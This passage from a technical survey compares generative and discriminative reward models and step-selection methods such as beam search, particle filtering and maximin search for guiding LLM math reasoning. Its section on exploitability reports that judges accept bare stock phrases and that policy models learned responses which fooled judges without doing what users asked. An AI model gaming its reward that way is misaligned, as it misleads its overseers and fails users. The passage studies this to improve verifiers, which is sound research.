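1. The model reads the problem and the partial solution and writes a check of each step. For the flamingo solution up to step 2, a good check would recompute a third of 18, get 12 pink flamingos and flag the 18 as a contradiction.
2. The software adds a question such as "Is the solution correct?" and reads the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the next word.
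3. The score is the probability of "Yes" divided by the sum of the two.
4. To reduce noise, the model writes several different checks and the software averages their scores.

With checks $v_1, \dots, v_K$, the score of a partial solution is

$$R(x_{1:t}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{P(\text{Yes} \mid q, x_{1:t}, v_k)}{P(\text{Yes} \mid q, x_{1:t}, v_k) + P(\text{No} \mid q, x_{1:t}, v_k)}$$

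In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) present ThinkPRM, a verifier of this kind. They warn that its scores cluster near 0 and 1 because the check usually determines the verdict before the model reaches the question. Suppose three of four checks catch the flamingo error and score 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05, while the fourth misses it and scores 0.97. The average is 0.27, close to the share of checks that approved (0.25).

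Scores averaged from a few approve-or-reject checks are coarse and noisy. Four checks give only about five distinct levels, so the scores are little help in choosing which four of ten approved candidates a beam search should keep. If a single check approves a step 80% of the time, the average of four checks has a standard error of 0.20.

*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) adds a calculation to the written check. For each step, the model writes an analysis and a short Python program, the software runs the program, and the model gives its verdict after reading the output. It keeps its checks of earlier steps, so it only has to write one for the newest step.

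GenPRM's labels measure something between correctness and progress. Zhao and colleagues sample completions to estimate the chance of success before and after each step, and accept the step if the chance after it is at least 80% of the chance before. The faulty step in the earlier flamingo example lowers the chance from 60% to 25%, a ratio of 0.42, so it fails. A hard Monte Carlo label would accept that step if even one completion succeeded. A step that only restates the question has a ratio of 1 and passes. Requiring every step to raise the chance of success would be stricter on such empty steps, but it lowered GenPRM's F1 on ProcessBench from 75.2 to 72.3, perhaps because sampling noise made many good steps seem to lower the chance.

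A generative verifier can also be an outcome model. In that case, it writes one check of the finished solution and gives one verdict, and it is trained on the checks whose verdicts match the final answer's label. Like an ordinary ORM, it isn't trained on partial solutions.

### What a written check costs

The 1,000 checks used to train ThinkPRM average 1,037 tokens for 9.5 steps, or about 110 tokens per step. The table applies that figure to a search with 16 candidates per round and ten-step solutions, with 50 tokens in each step. The policy model writes 8,000 tokens in every case. The last column gives the number of independent solutions the policy model could write with the same total computation, assuming the verifier is the same size.

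| Verifier | Tokens read | Tokens written | Written per scored step | Cost in independent solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative | 8,000 | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Generative, checks only the newest step | 8,000 | 17,600 | 110 | 67 |
| Generative, checks every step again each round | 44,000 | 96,800 | 605 | 298 |
| The same, with four checks per score | 44,000 | 387,200 | 2,420 | 878 |

Checking only the newest step saves a lot of compute, but if the verifier wrongly approves an early step, that approval stands for the rest of the search. Actual compute use may be higher than these figures. Khalifa and colleagues discarded training checks longer than 4,096 tokens, and the trained models typically write 1,000 to 5,000 tokens per check. GenPRM also has to write and run programs.

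Generative verifiers were also much slower than discriminative ones in measured time. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) timed discriminative and generative versions of outcome and process reward models (ORMs and PRMs), with ten checks per solution for the generative models. The discriminative models took 0.0005 seconds per finished solution, the generative PRM 0.031 and the generative ORM 0.057. The generative PRM was faster than the generative ORM because it stops at the first error it finds.

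Checking less often reduces computation. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) varied how much text the policy model writes between checks, and found that sparser checking generally became more competitive as the compute budget grew. A strong policy model can write several sound steps in a row, so the saved computation may be more useful for widening the beam. In the example, checking after steps 3, 6, 9 and 10 would halve the 96,800 tokens, but an error in step 1 would go unnoticed for two more steps.

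### Finding errors on a fixed test

GenPRM provides the clearest evidence that writing a check before giving a verdict helps. Zhao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on the same 23,000 examples, one to write a check first and one to answer "Yes" or "No" immediately. On ProcessBench, the direct model had an F1 of 60.0 and GenPRM had 75.2. Averaging eight checks raised GenPRM's score to 80.5, above the 78.3 of Qwen's 72-billion-parameter discriminative PRM. Most of the gain came from the written reasoning rather than the code. A version trained to write only the reasoning reached 78.8 with eight checks, while one trained to write only the code and read its output reached 69.6.

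GenPRM was trained on a small number of examples, but producing them took a lot of computation. Zhao and colleagues sampled up to 2,048 solutions per problem and 32 to 128 completions per step, then discarded about half of the candidate solutions because the sampled labels disagreed with those of a language-model judge. QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason at length, wrote the checks that GenPRM learned from. It was already a better verifier than GenPRM, scoring 83.7 on ProcessBench without further training.

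ThinkPRM needed fewer labels than a discriminative PRM. Khalifa and colleagues had an earlier version of QwQ check solutions from PRM800K, then trained ThinkPRM on 1,000 checks whose step verdicts all matched the human labels. These checks cover about 8,000 step labels. The discriminative PRM, trained from the same base model on all 712,000 labels, scored up to 8 points lower on ProcessBench.

The training helped small models most. Without it, more than half of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's outputs contained no usable verdict, because the model looped, ran out of space or began solving the problem itself. Training raised its F1 on ProcessBench's two hardest subsets from about 5 to 76. The 14-billion-parameter model's F1 rose from 72.8 to 87.3 on one subset and from 67.8 to 85.7 on the other. These scores are higher than GenPRM's, but they appear to measure only whether the verifier detected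 that a solution contained an error, while GenPRM also had to find the first wrong step. Random guessing scores 39.1 and 32.7 on this measure, which would be implausibly high if the verifier had to find that step.

### Guiding a search

*Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026) trained versions of one model on different labels and ran several tests on each. The best-of-N and beam search figures are accuracies in percent.

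| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-N | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 58.3 | 72.0 | 59.7 |
| Final answers only | 56.2 | 74.2 | 69.5 |
| Both | 65.8 | 74.4 | 72.2 |

Of the first two versions, the one with the higher ProcessBench score led to search results almost ten points worse. But the two kinds of label came from different collections of solutions, so differences in the amount and variety of data may explain part of the gap.

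The model in the table tracks whether a solution currently contains an unresolved error. For each step it predicts a *break* probability $\alpha_t$, the chance that the step spoils a sound solution, and a *repair* probability $\beta_t$, the chance that it puts right an unsound one. The probability that the solution is sound after step $t$ is then

$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1 - \alpha_t) + (1 - p_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

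with $p_0 = 1$. Suppose the flamingo steps have break probabilities of 0.02, 0.80, 0.05 and 0.02 and repair probabilities of 0.02. The score falls to 0.20 at step 2 and is still 0.21 at the end. If step 3 instead noticed the mistake and corrected it, with a repair probability of 0.90, the score would rise to 0.91. Conditional reward modeling, in which the score can never rise, has no way to credit that correction. Setting every repair probability to zero cost 3.3 points in beam search.

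The formula also lets the model learn from both step labels and final-answer labels. Step labels train the intermediate values of $p_t$. The final-answer label trains the last value and, because that value depends on every earlier break and repair, it trains those too. Blocking this influence on the earlier steps lowered beam search results by 6.7 points.

The same study compared this method with other 4-billion-parameter scorers that guided Qwen3-1.7B on MATH-500. The beam width was always 4.

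| Scorer | Learned from | 16 candidates | 32 candidates | 48 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | Step labels | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.4% |
| Pseudo-label PRM | Step labels and its own confident predictions | 68.2% | 64.4% | 65.7% |
| OVM | Final answers | 73.1% | 75.2% | 74.9% |
| State propagation | Step labels and final answers | 76.0% | 78.6% | 79.8% |

Elsewhere the study reports that Qwen3-1.7B solves 65.8% of these problems in a single attempt. If the generation settings were the same, searching with the ordinary PRM gave lower accuracy than not searching. But the same kind of PRM raised accuracy to 76.0% when it chose among finished solutions. It had step labels from only a fifth of PRM800K, so a better-trained PRM would probably have done better in the search. Qwen's 7-billion-parameter PRM reached 74.0% to 75.8% in the same search, and the OVM matched it without any step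 labels.

The pseudo-label PRM did no better than a single attempt when it chose from 32 or 48 candidates. Its best-of-N accuracy exactly equaled single-attempt accuracy with Qwen3-1.7B and one of the Llama models, which suggests that the PRM gave nearly all finished solutions the same score. A PRM that learns from its own confident predictions can easily become more confident without becoming more accurate.

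The study didn't test a generative verifier. The main evidence on generative verifiers in guided search comes from Khalifa and colleagues, who used a 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM to guide Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 100 problems from MATH-500. The search generated four candidate next steps for each partial solution and kept up to 16 partial solutions. ThinkPRM outperformed a discriminative PRM with the same base model by about 5 points. With 16 beams, it also outperformed the better of two larger public PRMs by more than 7 points, and averaging four checks added more than 5 points to its accuracy.

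That result is encouraging, but the evidence is thin. A 5-point lead on 100 problems is only five problems, and if the two methods disagreed on 15 of the 100, the lead's standard error would be about 4 points. The public PRMs were also easy to beat. One came from Math-Shepherd and the other from RLHFlow, and in tests by Liu and colleagues, PRMs from both projects had guided a Llama model to worse results than majority voting. More importantly, the comparison matches the number of beams but ignores the computation used by the checks. By the estimate above, a discriminative PRM could guide a search several times larger with the same total computation. That might close the gap, unless the larger search only finds more of the PRM's errors.

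The same experiments also compared outcome and process labels. Khalifa and colleagues trained one verifier on 65,000 checks that agreed with every step label, and another on 128,000 checks that agreed only with the final answer. The second guided beam search substantially worse despite having almost twice the data. This is compatible with the success of the OVM because the two models learn different things from the final answer. An OVM learns how often similar partial solutions succeed, whereas a generative verifier learns to write a particular check, which can reach the right verdict on a solution while misjudging its steps.

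GenPRM has been tested even less as a guide for search. Zhao and colleagues used it to choose among finished solutions and to give the policy model feedback for revising them.

### Other subjects and longer solutions

Lee and colleagues compared all four types of verifier under the same protocol, first in mathematics and then on MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions from 14 subjects, including law, health and physics. The verifiers chose among finished solutions, so the comparison did not directly test step-level search.

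In mathematics, the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, as usual, and generative verifiers beat both. On MMLU-Pro, the discriminative ORM and PRM were about equal, the generative PRM did worse, and the generative ORM was best overall on solutions from five policy models. The generative ORM also did best on graduate-level science questions. On medical and legal questions, both generative types clearly beat the discriminative ones.

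One explanation is that a process verifier has more chances to make a mistake in a long solution. If it wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, and its errors are independent, it rejects about 10% of sound five-step solutions and 33% of sound twenty-step ones. Lee and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a process verifier's expected squared error in the logarithm of the score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an outcome verifier's stays below a fixed limit. But that limit depends on their assumption that the variance of the outcome verifier's errors is bounded, so only experiments can show whether long solutions are also harder to judge as a whole.

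The experiments support the explanation mainly for generative PRMs. Across the 14 MMLU-Pro subjects, the generative PRM's gain over majority voting had a correlation of −0.61 with the average number of steps, compared with only −0.06 for the discriminative PRM. The outcome models had positive correlations of 0.32 and 0.40, but with so few subjects these could easily be due to chance.

Process verifiers also did badly on solutions that contain a wrong step but end with the right answer, which made up 15.3% of the ProcessBench solutions. Lee and colleagues count rejecting these solutions as a failure, which is reasonable if the policy model later corrected its error. But if it reached the right answer by luck, a verifier that measures correctness should reject the solution. The distinction matters less for search, because in both cases the partial solution could still lead to the right answer.

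The generative PRM's trouble may come more from its training data than from length itself. Its training set kept only checks whose verdicts matched the labels on every step. If each verdict matches 95% of the time, a check of a ten-step solution survives the filter 60% of the time and a check of a thirty-step solution only 21%, so the training set contains few long solutions. On MMLU-Pro, 94,156 checks survived for the generative PRM, compared with 171,780 for the generative ORM, and the subjects whose mix of lengths shifted most tended to show the smallest gains. Relaxing the filter kept more checks, but it did little to restore the mix of lengths and didn't improve accuracy, so the cause isn't settled. ThinkPRM and GenPRM use similar filters, and either could have the same weakness on long solutions.

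The step labels for MMLU-Pro came from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and probably contain many errors. When Lee and colleagues flipped some of PRM800K's labels, the discriminative PRM's performance dropped sharply, and the generative PRM's dropped much less. The argument for outcome verifiers outside mathematics therefore depends partly on step labels being unreliable, and it would weaken if good ones became available.

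### Whether the advantage survives a growing budget

With enough computation, generative verifiers can beat majority voting, but the amount is large. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, used one model both to write solutions and to check them. If a check is $\lambda$ times as long as a solution, then $S$ solutions with $V$ checks each cost as much as

$$C = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

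solutions without checks. With $\lambda = 2$, as in their main experiments, four solutions with 32 checks each cost as much as 260 unchecked solutions.

With Llama-3.1-8B on 128 MATH problems, the verifier needed 8 times as much computation as majority voting to match its accuracy. With 128 times the computation, it beat voting's best result by 3.8%. It could overtake voting because voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions. The gain was largest on the hardest MATH problems, where it reached 30% in relative terms. On AIME 2024, the verifier was almost twice as accurate as voting but used 256 times the computation.

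The pattern was similar for other models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama gained 1.7% on MATH with 64 times the computation, and QwQ-32B gained 2.5% on AIME 2025 with 16 times. Some of these gains are tiny in absolute terms. On the 64 science questions that Singhi and colleagues also tested, a 2.5% gain is fewer than two questions.

They also fitted a rule for dividing a compute budget $C$ between solutions and checks. The best number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$, and the best number of checks per solution grew as $C^{0.39}$. With ten times the budget, it is therefore best to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often.

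Weighting votes by a verifier's scores is a stronger low-compute alternative than plain voting. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter discriminative verifier to score solutions from a 32-billion-parameter policy model. With 32 solutions per problem on AIME 2025, majority voting reached 66.6%, taking the highest-scoring solution reached 60.8%, and weighting the votes by score reached 68.8%. Scoring added 2% to the compute used to generate the solutions.

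For comparison, they also combined the vote with scores from Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter generative verifier. Checking a solution once with Heimdall took over 50% more computation than writing it. That is nearly 76 times the computation needed for discriminative scoring, though the difference in model size alone accounts for a factor of about 20. Heimdall did best with two checks per solution, but even then it outperformed the discriminative method only when the budget exceeded the computation needed to write about 35 solutions without checking them. That budget is enough to write and check eight or nine solutions with Heimdall, or to write and score 34 with the discriminative method.

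This crossover comes much earlier than the one Singhi and colleagues found. Heimdall may be a better verifier, but the rule for choosing the answer probably matters too. Singhi and colleagues picked the single solution with the highest average score, which ignores how many solutions reached each answer. GenPRM's results show a similar crossover on a set of competition problems, where majority voting did better than GenPRM with a small token budget but worse with a large one.

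All these comparisons concern finished solutions. A generative verifier uses more tokens in a guided search, because it has to check candidates at every round, and the search then drops most of them. It would take fewer tokens to guide the search with a discriminative PRM or an OVM and use the generative verifier only at the end. In the example with 16 candidates, checking the 16 finished solutions once takes 17,600 tokens instead of 96,800. The errors that misdirected the search also wouldn't automatically decide the final answer.

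### Whether written checks are harder to exploit

There are good reasons to expect it. A discriminative verifier can respond to any feature that accompanied correct steps in its training data, such as a confident tone. When a generative verifier recomputes a third of 18, the result doesn't depend on the step's tone. The results of GenPRM's programs also don't depend on the verifier's own arithmetic. Averaging several checks reduces the effect of errors that occur in only some of them.

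None of this protects against errors the checks share. The verifier reads the solution before it writes, so a persuasive wrong step can mislead every check in the same way, and averaging then only makes the wrong score more stable. Khalifa and colleagues also found that, within a single check, ThinkPRM is more likely to reject later steps once it has judged one incorrect. This could cause a search to discard a solution that has just corrected an earlier mistake.

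Generic phrases can fool generative verifiers too. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025, a different team from GenPRM's) found that many language-model judges often accept a reply that contains only a stock opening and no solution, even when given the correct answer. Having the judge write out its reasoning and taking a majority vote over five checks doesn't reliably help and sometimes makes the problem worse. They trained the judge on 20,000 opening sentences labeled as wrong, which brought false acceptances close to zero for the phrases they tested. The same training couldn't be applied directly to a step-level verifier, because an opening sentence is a legitimate first step and should score low only on progress.

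The most direct test of the claim comes from reinforcement learning on open-ended requests. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained judges with and without written reasoning to imitate a larger model, which served as the standard of quality. They then trained policy models on the judges' scores. When the judges scored without reasoning, the policy models soon showed ordinary over-optimization, as the judge's score rose while the larger model's fell. When the judges reasoned first, both scores rose.

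Most of the apparent improvement was not real. The best-scoring policy models had learned to write responses that judges scored highly even though they didn't do what the user asked. These responses also got high scores from the larger model and from GPT-4.1, the judge on a public benchmark. The judge's written reasoning made simple exploits less effective, so training produced one that worked on stronger judges as well. The judges' agreement with the larger model on a fixed test had not revealed the problem, since the two kinds of judge differed only slightly on it after training.

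Training applies far more optimization pressure than search, and mathematics problems have checkable answers, so such a failure would be easier to notice in mathematics. The result is still a reason not to use a second language model as the only check on the first. It is safer to measure a search by its accuracy on problems with known answers.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to compare outcome, process and generative verifiers under rising search pressure. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* increases the size of the candidate pool but does not include a generative verifier, Khalifa and colleagues do not test an OVM, and Lee and colleagues do not test guided search.

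A suitable experiment would train an OVM, a discriminative PRM and a generative PRM from the same base model, on the same solutions, with both step labels and final answers available. A fourth model would learn to answer "Yes" or "No" without writing a check, as in Zhao and colleagues' test, to separate the effect of writing the check from that of the training method. Each model would guide the same policy model in a beam search of width 4, with pools of 16, 64 and 256 candidates, on about 500 mathematics problems and about 500 in another subject. A plain majority vote would choose every final answer, so that the verifier could affect only the search.

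The results would need two comparisons. The first would compare verifiers at the same pool sizes and measure how the accuracy of high-scoring solutions changes as the pool grows. If solutions that score above 0.9 are right 85% of the time in the small search and 60% of the time in the large one, the larger search has found errors to exploit. If that drop is smaller for the generative PRM than for the fourth model, written checks are harder to exploit. The second would compare verifiers at equal computation, to test whether the difference justifies the computation it requires. The OVM might perform best on this comparison even if it is the easiest to exploit.

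The amount of computation is manageable if the verifier checks only the newest step. With ten-step solutions and 256 candidates, it would generate about 280,000 tokens per problem, or 140 million for 500 problems. Rechecking every step in each round would raise the total to about 770 million.

For now, the choice has to rest on partial evidence. Lee and colleagues found that discriminative verifiers lost much more accuracy than generative ones when trained on a single subject, so a generative verifier is the better choice when labels are scarce. In the table, a large budget means one at which majority voting has stopped improving.

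| Budget | Domain | Solution length | Suitable verifier | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Mathematics | Short | Discriminative PRM, or an OVM if only final answers are available | Several guided searches, with large differences between PRMs |
| Small | Mathematics | Long, with corrections | OVM or state propagation | Indirect, from the benefit of modeling repairs |
| Small | Mixed | Any | Discriminative ORM on finished solutions, combined with a vote | Lee and colleagues for the type, Montgomery and colleagues for the vote |
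| Large | Mathematics | Short | Generative PRM | Best-of-N for GenPRM, one guided search on 100 problems for ThinkPRM |
| Large | Mixed | Long, with corrections | Generative ORM on finished solutions | Lee and colleagues, best-of-N only |

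## Selecting steps so that scoring errors do less damage

Any verifier that guides a search will get some scores wrong. Changing the rule for selecting steps, while keeping the same verifier, can make one bad score less likely to remove the last viable path. This takes less computation than other remedies, which do extra computation for each score or retrain the verifier.

### Sampling instead of ranking

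Beam search always keeps the highest-scoring candidates. *Stochastic selection* instead draws candidates at random, favoring those with higher scores. The probabilities usually come from a softmax, the formula REBASE uses to divide its budget. The softmax makes a candidate's probability proportional to $e^{R/\tau}$, where $R$ is its score and $\tau$ is the temperature. The table gives the probabilities for three candidates at three temperatures.

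| Score | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 81.3% | 40.5% | 34.1% |
| 0.75 | 18.1% | 34.9% | 33.5% |
| 0.40 | 0.5% | 24.6% | 32.4% |

At a temperature of 0.1, the weakest candidate is almost never drawn, so the rule is close to ranking by score. At a temperature of 1, it gets a quarter of the draws. PRM scores usually lie between 0 and 1, so at this temperature no candidate can be more than 2.7 times as likely as another. At a temperature of 10, the limit is 1.1 times, so the choice is almost random.

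Yu and colleagues tested all three temperatures with DeepSeekMath 7B, using OVM-guided searches that keep eight of 64 candidates, as in their analysis of failures. They measured how often the search kept at least one valid candidate when the pool contained one. The gains over keeping the top eight are in percentage points.

| Problems | τ = 0.1 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
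| MATH | 2.8 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| MATH level 4, left out of training | 8.7 | 11.8 | 11.2 |
| MATH level 5, left out of training | 5.3 | 10.3 | 11.2 |

On every benchmark harder than GSM8K, choosing candidates almost at random did about as well as any other setting. This can happen even when the verifier is useful. If a quarter of the 64 candidates are valid, picking eight at random keeps at least one valid candidate 91% of the time. The verifier's top eight are often closely related, so they are more likely to be all valid or all invalid together.

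But this measure counts one valid candidate out of eight as a full success. Choosing at random leaves the average share of valid candidates at a quarter, and a search that did so at every step would find correct solutions about as slowly as independent sampling does. Yu and colleagues didn't measure the accuracy of final answers, so these gains may not carry over to it.

### Particle filtering

*Particle filtering* turns random selection into a complete search. Engineers have long used it to track ships and aircraft with noisy sensors, and Puri, Sudalairaj and colleagues (2025), in *Rollout Roulette*, adapted it to language models. Each "particle" is a partial solution:

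1. Write $N$ first steps.
2. Score each particle with the PRM and turn the scores into probabilities with a softmax.
3. Draw $N$ particles from the current set, with replacement, so that some get several copies and others disappear.
4. Write one next step for each, and repeat from 2 until every solution is complete.

The policy model writes about as much text as it would for $N$ independent solutions. Puri and colleagues treat each score as the probability that a step is acceptable, and aim to sample solutions in proportion to

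$$\prod_{t} p(x_t \mid q, x_{1:t-1}) \prod_{t} \hat r(x_{1:t})$$

where $p$ is the policy model's probability for a step and $\hat r$ is the PRM's score. They argue that the single highest-scoring solution is very sensitive to errors in $\hat r$, while a sample from the whole distribution is less so.

How much protection this gives depends on how scores are converted into weights. Xu's *Particle filtering for better LLM reasoning* gives a real example in which the PRM scored the first step of a wrong solution 0.9453 and that of a right one 0.5156. Suppose a set of 16 particles contains one like the right step and 15 like the wrong one. Beam search with a width of 4 would certainly drop the right one. The table shows its chance of surviving one round of particle filtering.

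| Weight for a score $r$ | Wrong step's weight relative to the right step's | Right step survives |
|---|---|---|
| $r$ | 1.8 | 44% |
| $e^{r}$ | 1.5 | 49% |
| $r/(1-r)$, the odds | 16 | 6% |

The middle row shows the formula Puri and colleagues published. The last row shows implementations that apply the softmax to log-odds, which makes low-scoring steps much less likely to be selected.

Drawing with replacement also loses paths by chance. Even if all 16 particles had equal weights, each would have a 36% chance of disappearing in any round. *Systematic resampling* avoids most of these losses by making a single random draw and taking the other picks at even intervals from it. With equal weights it keeps every particle exactly once, and in the middle row it would raise the right step's chance of survival from 49% to 67%.

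Puri and colleagues compared particle filtering with weighted best-of-N and DVTS, using Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and a budget of 64. These are the accuracies on MATH-500.

| Policy model | One attempt | Weighted best-of-64 | DVTS | Particle filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 26.8% | 47.8% | 52.8% | 59.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.9% | 59.0% | 65.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 70.0% | 82.8% | 83.4% | 85.4% |
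| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.6% | 84.6% | 85.4% | 87.0% |

DVTS needed a budget of 32 with the smaller Llama model and 128 with the larger one to match particle filtering at a budget of 8. Particle filtering led by only about 2 points with the Qwen models, which leave less room for improvement.

The evidence against ordinary beam search is weaker. Xu reports that, with a general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, particle filtering scored 79.3% on MATH-500 and beam search scored 76.2%. Particle filtering also led by 3 to 4 points on finance and chemistry questions. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (Giannone, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the reverse with a similar policy model, 60.2% for particle filtering and 62.5% for beam search, but the gap is only three problems out of 128.

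The comparison with ship tracking is also limited because a PRM's errors may persist from step to step. In Xu's simulation, a filter with 500 particles reduced the average position error from 0.76 to 0.46, using only the noisy sensor's readings. The sensor's error was new at every reading, so errors tended to cancel out over time. A PRM that overrates a wrong first step may go on overrating everything built on it, and the filter will then copy that path round after round.

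### Delaying the collapse

This can happen within a few rounds. Giannone and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gives early steps high scores that their real chance of success doesn't justify, so a few particles soon hold most of the weight. They measure this with the *effective sample size*,

$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where the weights $w_i$ add up to 1. It equals $N$ when all weights are equal and 1 when one particle has everything. If four of 16 particles share the weight equally and the rest have almost none, it is 4.

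Their *entropic particle filtering* raises the softmax temperature when the effective sample size is low. At step $t$ of at most $T$, the temperature is

$$\frac{N}{\mathrm{ESS}}\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right)$$

In the example, it starts at 4. A particle that would otherwise be 16 times as likely as another to be copied is then only twice as likely, because $16^{1/4} = 2$.

The method applies this formula only in the first half of the steps, and only when the effective sample size is at most half of $N$. Anyone reusing the formula should keep both conditions, because together they keep the temperature at 1 or above. Without them, the temperature would fall towards zero near the end and make the selection greedier than ordinary particle filtering. With scores between 0 and 1 and weights of $e^r$, the effective sample size can never fall below 79% of $N$, so the correction would never start.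 Giannone and colleagues presumably used a steeper conversion from scores to weights.

The paper tests the method on AIME 2024 and 2025 with four Qwen policy models and budgets of 2 to 32 particles. Averaged over all budgets and all eight pairs of model and year, it solved about 2 percentage points more problems than ordinary particle filtering. The gain was 3.9 points when the average was weighted towards large budgets and 0.3 points when it was weighted towards small ones, although the paper describes the advantage as largest at small budgets. With two or four particles, there is little variety to preserve. Each year's set has 30 problems, so even a gain of 3.9 points is only about one more problem solved per set.

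### Choosing a varied set

Random selection gives low-scoring candidates a chance of being kept, whatever they contain. Joo and Klabjan's *maximin search* instead tries to select a set of candidates that would still be good if the PRM's errors were as harmful as is plausible.

"Plausibly" needs a definition, because with unlimited errors every set is equally bad. Joo and Klabjan assume that similar partial solutions have similar errors, so if the PRM overrates one, it probably overrates its rewordings too. They take the PRM's internal vector for each candidate and compute the squared distance $d_{ij}^2 = 2 - 2\cos\theta_{ij}$, where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between two vectors. A kernel turns distance into similarity:

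$$K_{ij} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2m}\right)$$

Here $m$ is the median squared distance between candidates in the pool. Similarity is 1 for identical candidates and close to 0 for very different ones.

If $B$ limits the size of the error, the worst total error for a set $S$ is exactly $B$ times the square root of the sum of all similarities within the set. The search therefore keeps the set that maximises

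$$\sum_{i \in S} s_i - B\sqrt{\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{j \in S} K_{ij}}$$

where $s_i$ is the PRM's score. If $B = 0$, this is ordinary beam search.

In an example using candidates A (0.90), B (0.85) and E (0.75) from the earlier comparison of beam search and DVTS, the search can keep two. If A and B are near-rewordings with a similarity of 0.95, and E has a similarity of 0.20 to both, the square root is 1.97 for A with B and 1.55 for A with E. With an error limit of 0.3, the value of the pair is 1.75 − 0.59 = 1.16 for A and B and 1.65 − 0.46 = 1.19 for A and E, so the search keeps A and E. Below a limit of about 0.23, it would keep A and B. Unlike DVTS, it doesn't reserve a place for E's descendants, which have to be selected in the next round to stay in the search.

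There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 candidates from 64, which is too many to check. The algorithm instead replaces the square root with a simpler penalty, builds a set by adding the candidates that improve the total most, and then swaps candidates in and out as long as the swaps help. It repeats this for several versions of the penalty and keeps the set that scores best on the original formula. This added only about 0.3% to the running time.

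Joo and Klabjan compared maximin search with greedy decoding, beam search on the policy model's own probabilities, PRM-guided beam search, and best-of-N with and without a bonus for resembling the other solutions. They tested two policy models (Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and Phi-3.5-mini) on four sets of problems at two budgets, giving 16 settings. Maximin search came first in ten settings and tied for first in four.

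The paper also reports an average improvement of 17–35% over PRM-guided beam search, but its accuracy figures give averages of only 3–28%, depending on the policy model and budget. Most of that improvement comes from AIME, where a rise from 8.9% to 16.7%, or about two more problems solved, counts as an 88% improvement. On GSM8K and MATH-500, individual results ranged from a loss of 0.2 percentage points to a gain of 4.4, and the average gain was about 2 points, which is still worthwhile for a method that needs no training.

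Setting the error limit is the weak point. On 100 MATH-500 problems, fixed limits between 0.03 and 1 gave accuracies from 71% to 78%. An automatic rule that bases the limit on how much the PRM's scores vary within a solution gave 79%. But this rule would give a large limit to the flamingo solution, whose scores drop from 1.00 to 0.19 and recover, and a small one to a wrong solution with steady high scores, where caution is most needed.

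The kernel's similarity values can also be misleading. A pair of steps at the median distance always has a similarity of 0.61, even when the whole pool consists of near-duplicates, so the search may choose lower-scoring steps for trivial differences in wording. The penalty also discourages keeping both steps when they differ only in a crucial digit.

### Scoring a continuation

Another remedy leaves the selection rule alone and extends lookahead search to the end of the solution. Yu and colleagues completed each candidate once, scored the finished solution with the same OVM, and mixed the two scores:

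$$\lambda\, r_{\text{finished}} + (1 - \lambda)\, v_{\text{partial}}$$

Ignoring the partial score ($\lambda = 1$) worked best. It improved selection by 1.8 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on MATH. On the problems left out of training, it improved selection by 6.0 points at level 4 and 2.5 at level 5. An equal mix made selection slightly worse on MATH.

The OVM judged finished solutions better than unfinished ones, but random selection gained more on the harder problems and needed no extra computation. A single completion is also a noisy test. If the policy model succeeds from a candidate 25% of the time, one completion will usually reach a wrong answer, and an accurate verifier will then reject the candidate. For ten-step solutions, completing every candidate in every round means generating 55 steps for each place in the pool instead of 10.

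Giannone and colleagues use a less compute-intensive lookahead of one step in their particle filter. The filter multiplies each particle's weight by the PRM's score for the extra step before resampling, then discards that step. Averaged over budgets, this raised accuracy on AIME by 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points with two small Qwen3 models. Those comparisons use equal numbers of particles, but the extra steps roughly double the text that the policy model writes. On AIME 2024, the filter with lookahead needed only a quarter to a half as many particles for about the same accuracy, which would offset the extra text.

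### Correcting the scores and setting the budget

If a PRM is consistently too optimistic, one can measure and correct the error. Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, grouped partial solutions by score and compared the scores with the policy model's actual success rates. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy model, the scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B were off by an average of 10 percentage points on MATH-500 and 35 points on AIME.

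To correct them, Park and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 500 MATH training problems, then completed every partial solution eight times to estimate its chance of success. With ten steps per solution, that is about 320,000 completions. They then fine-tuned a small part of the PRM to predict the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the success rate instead of one score.

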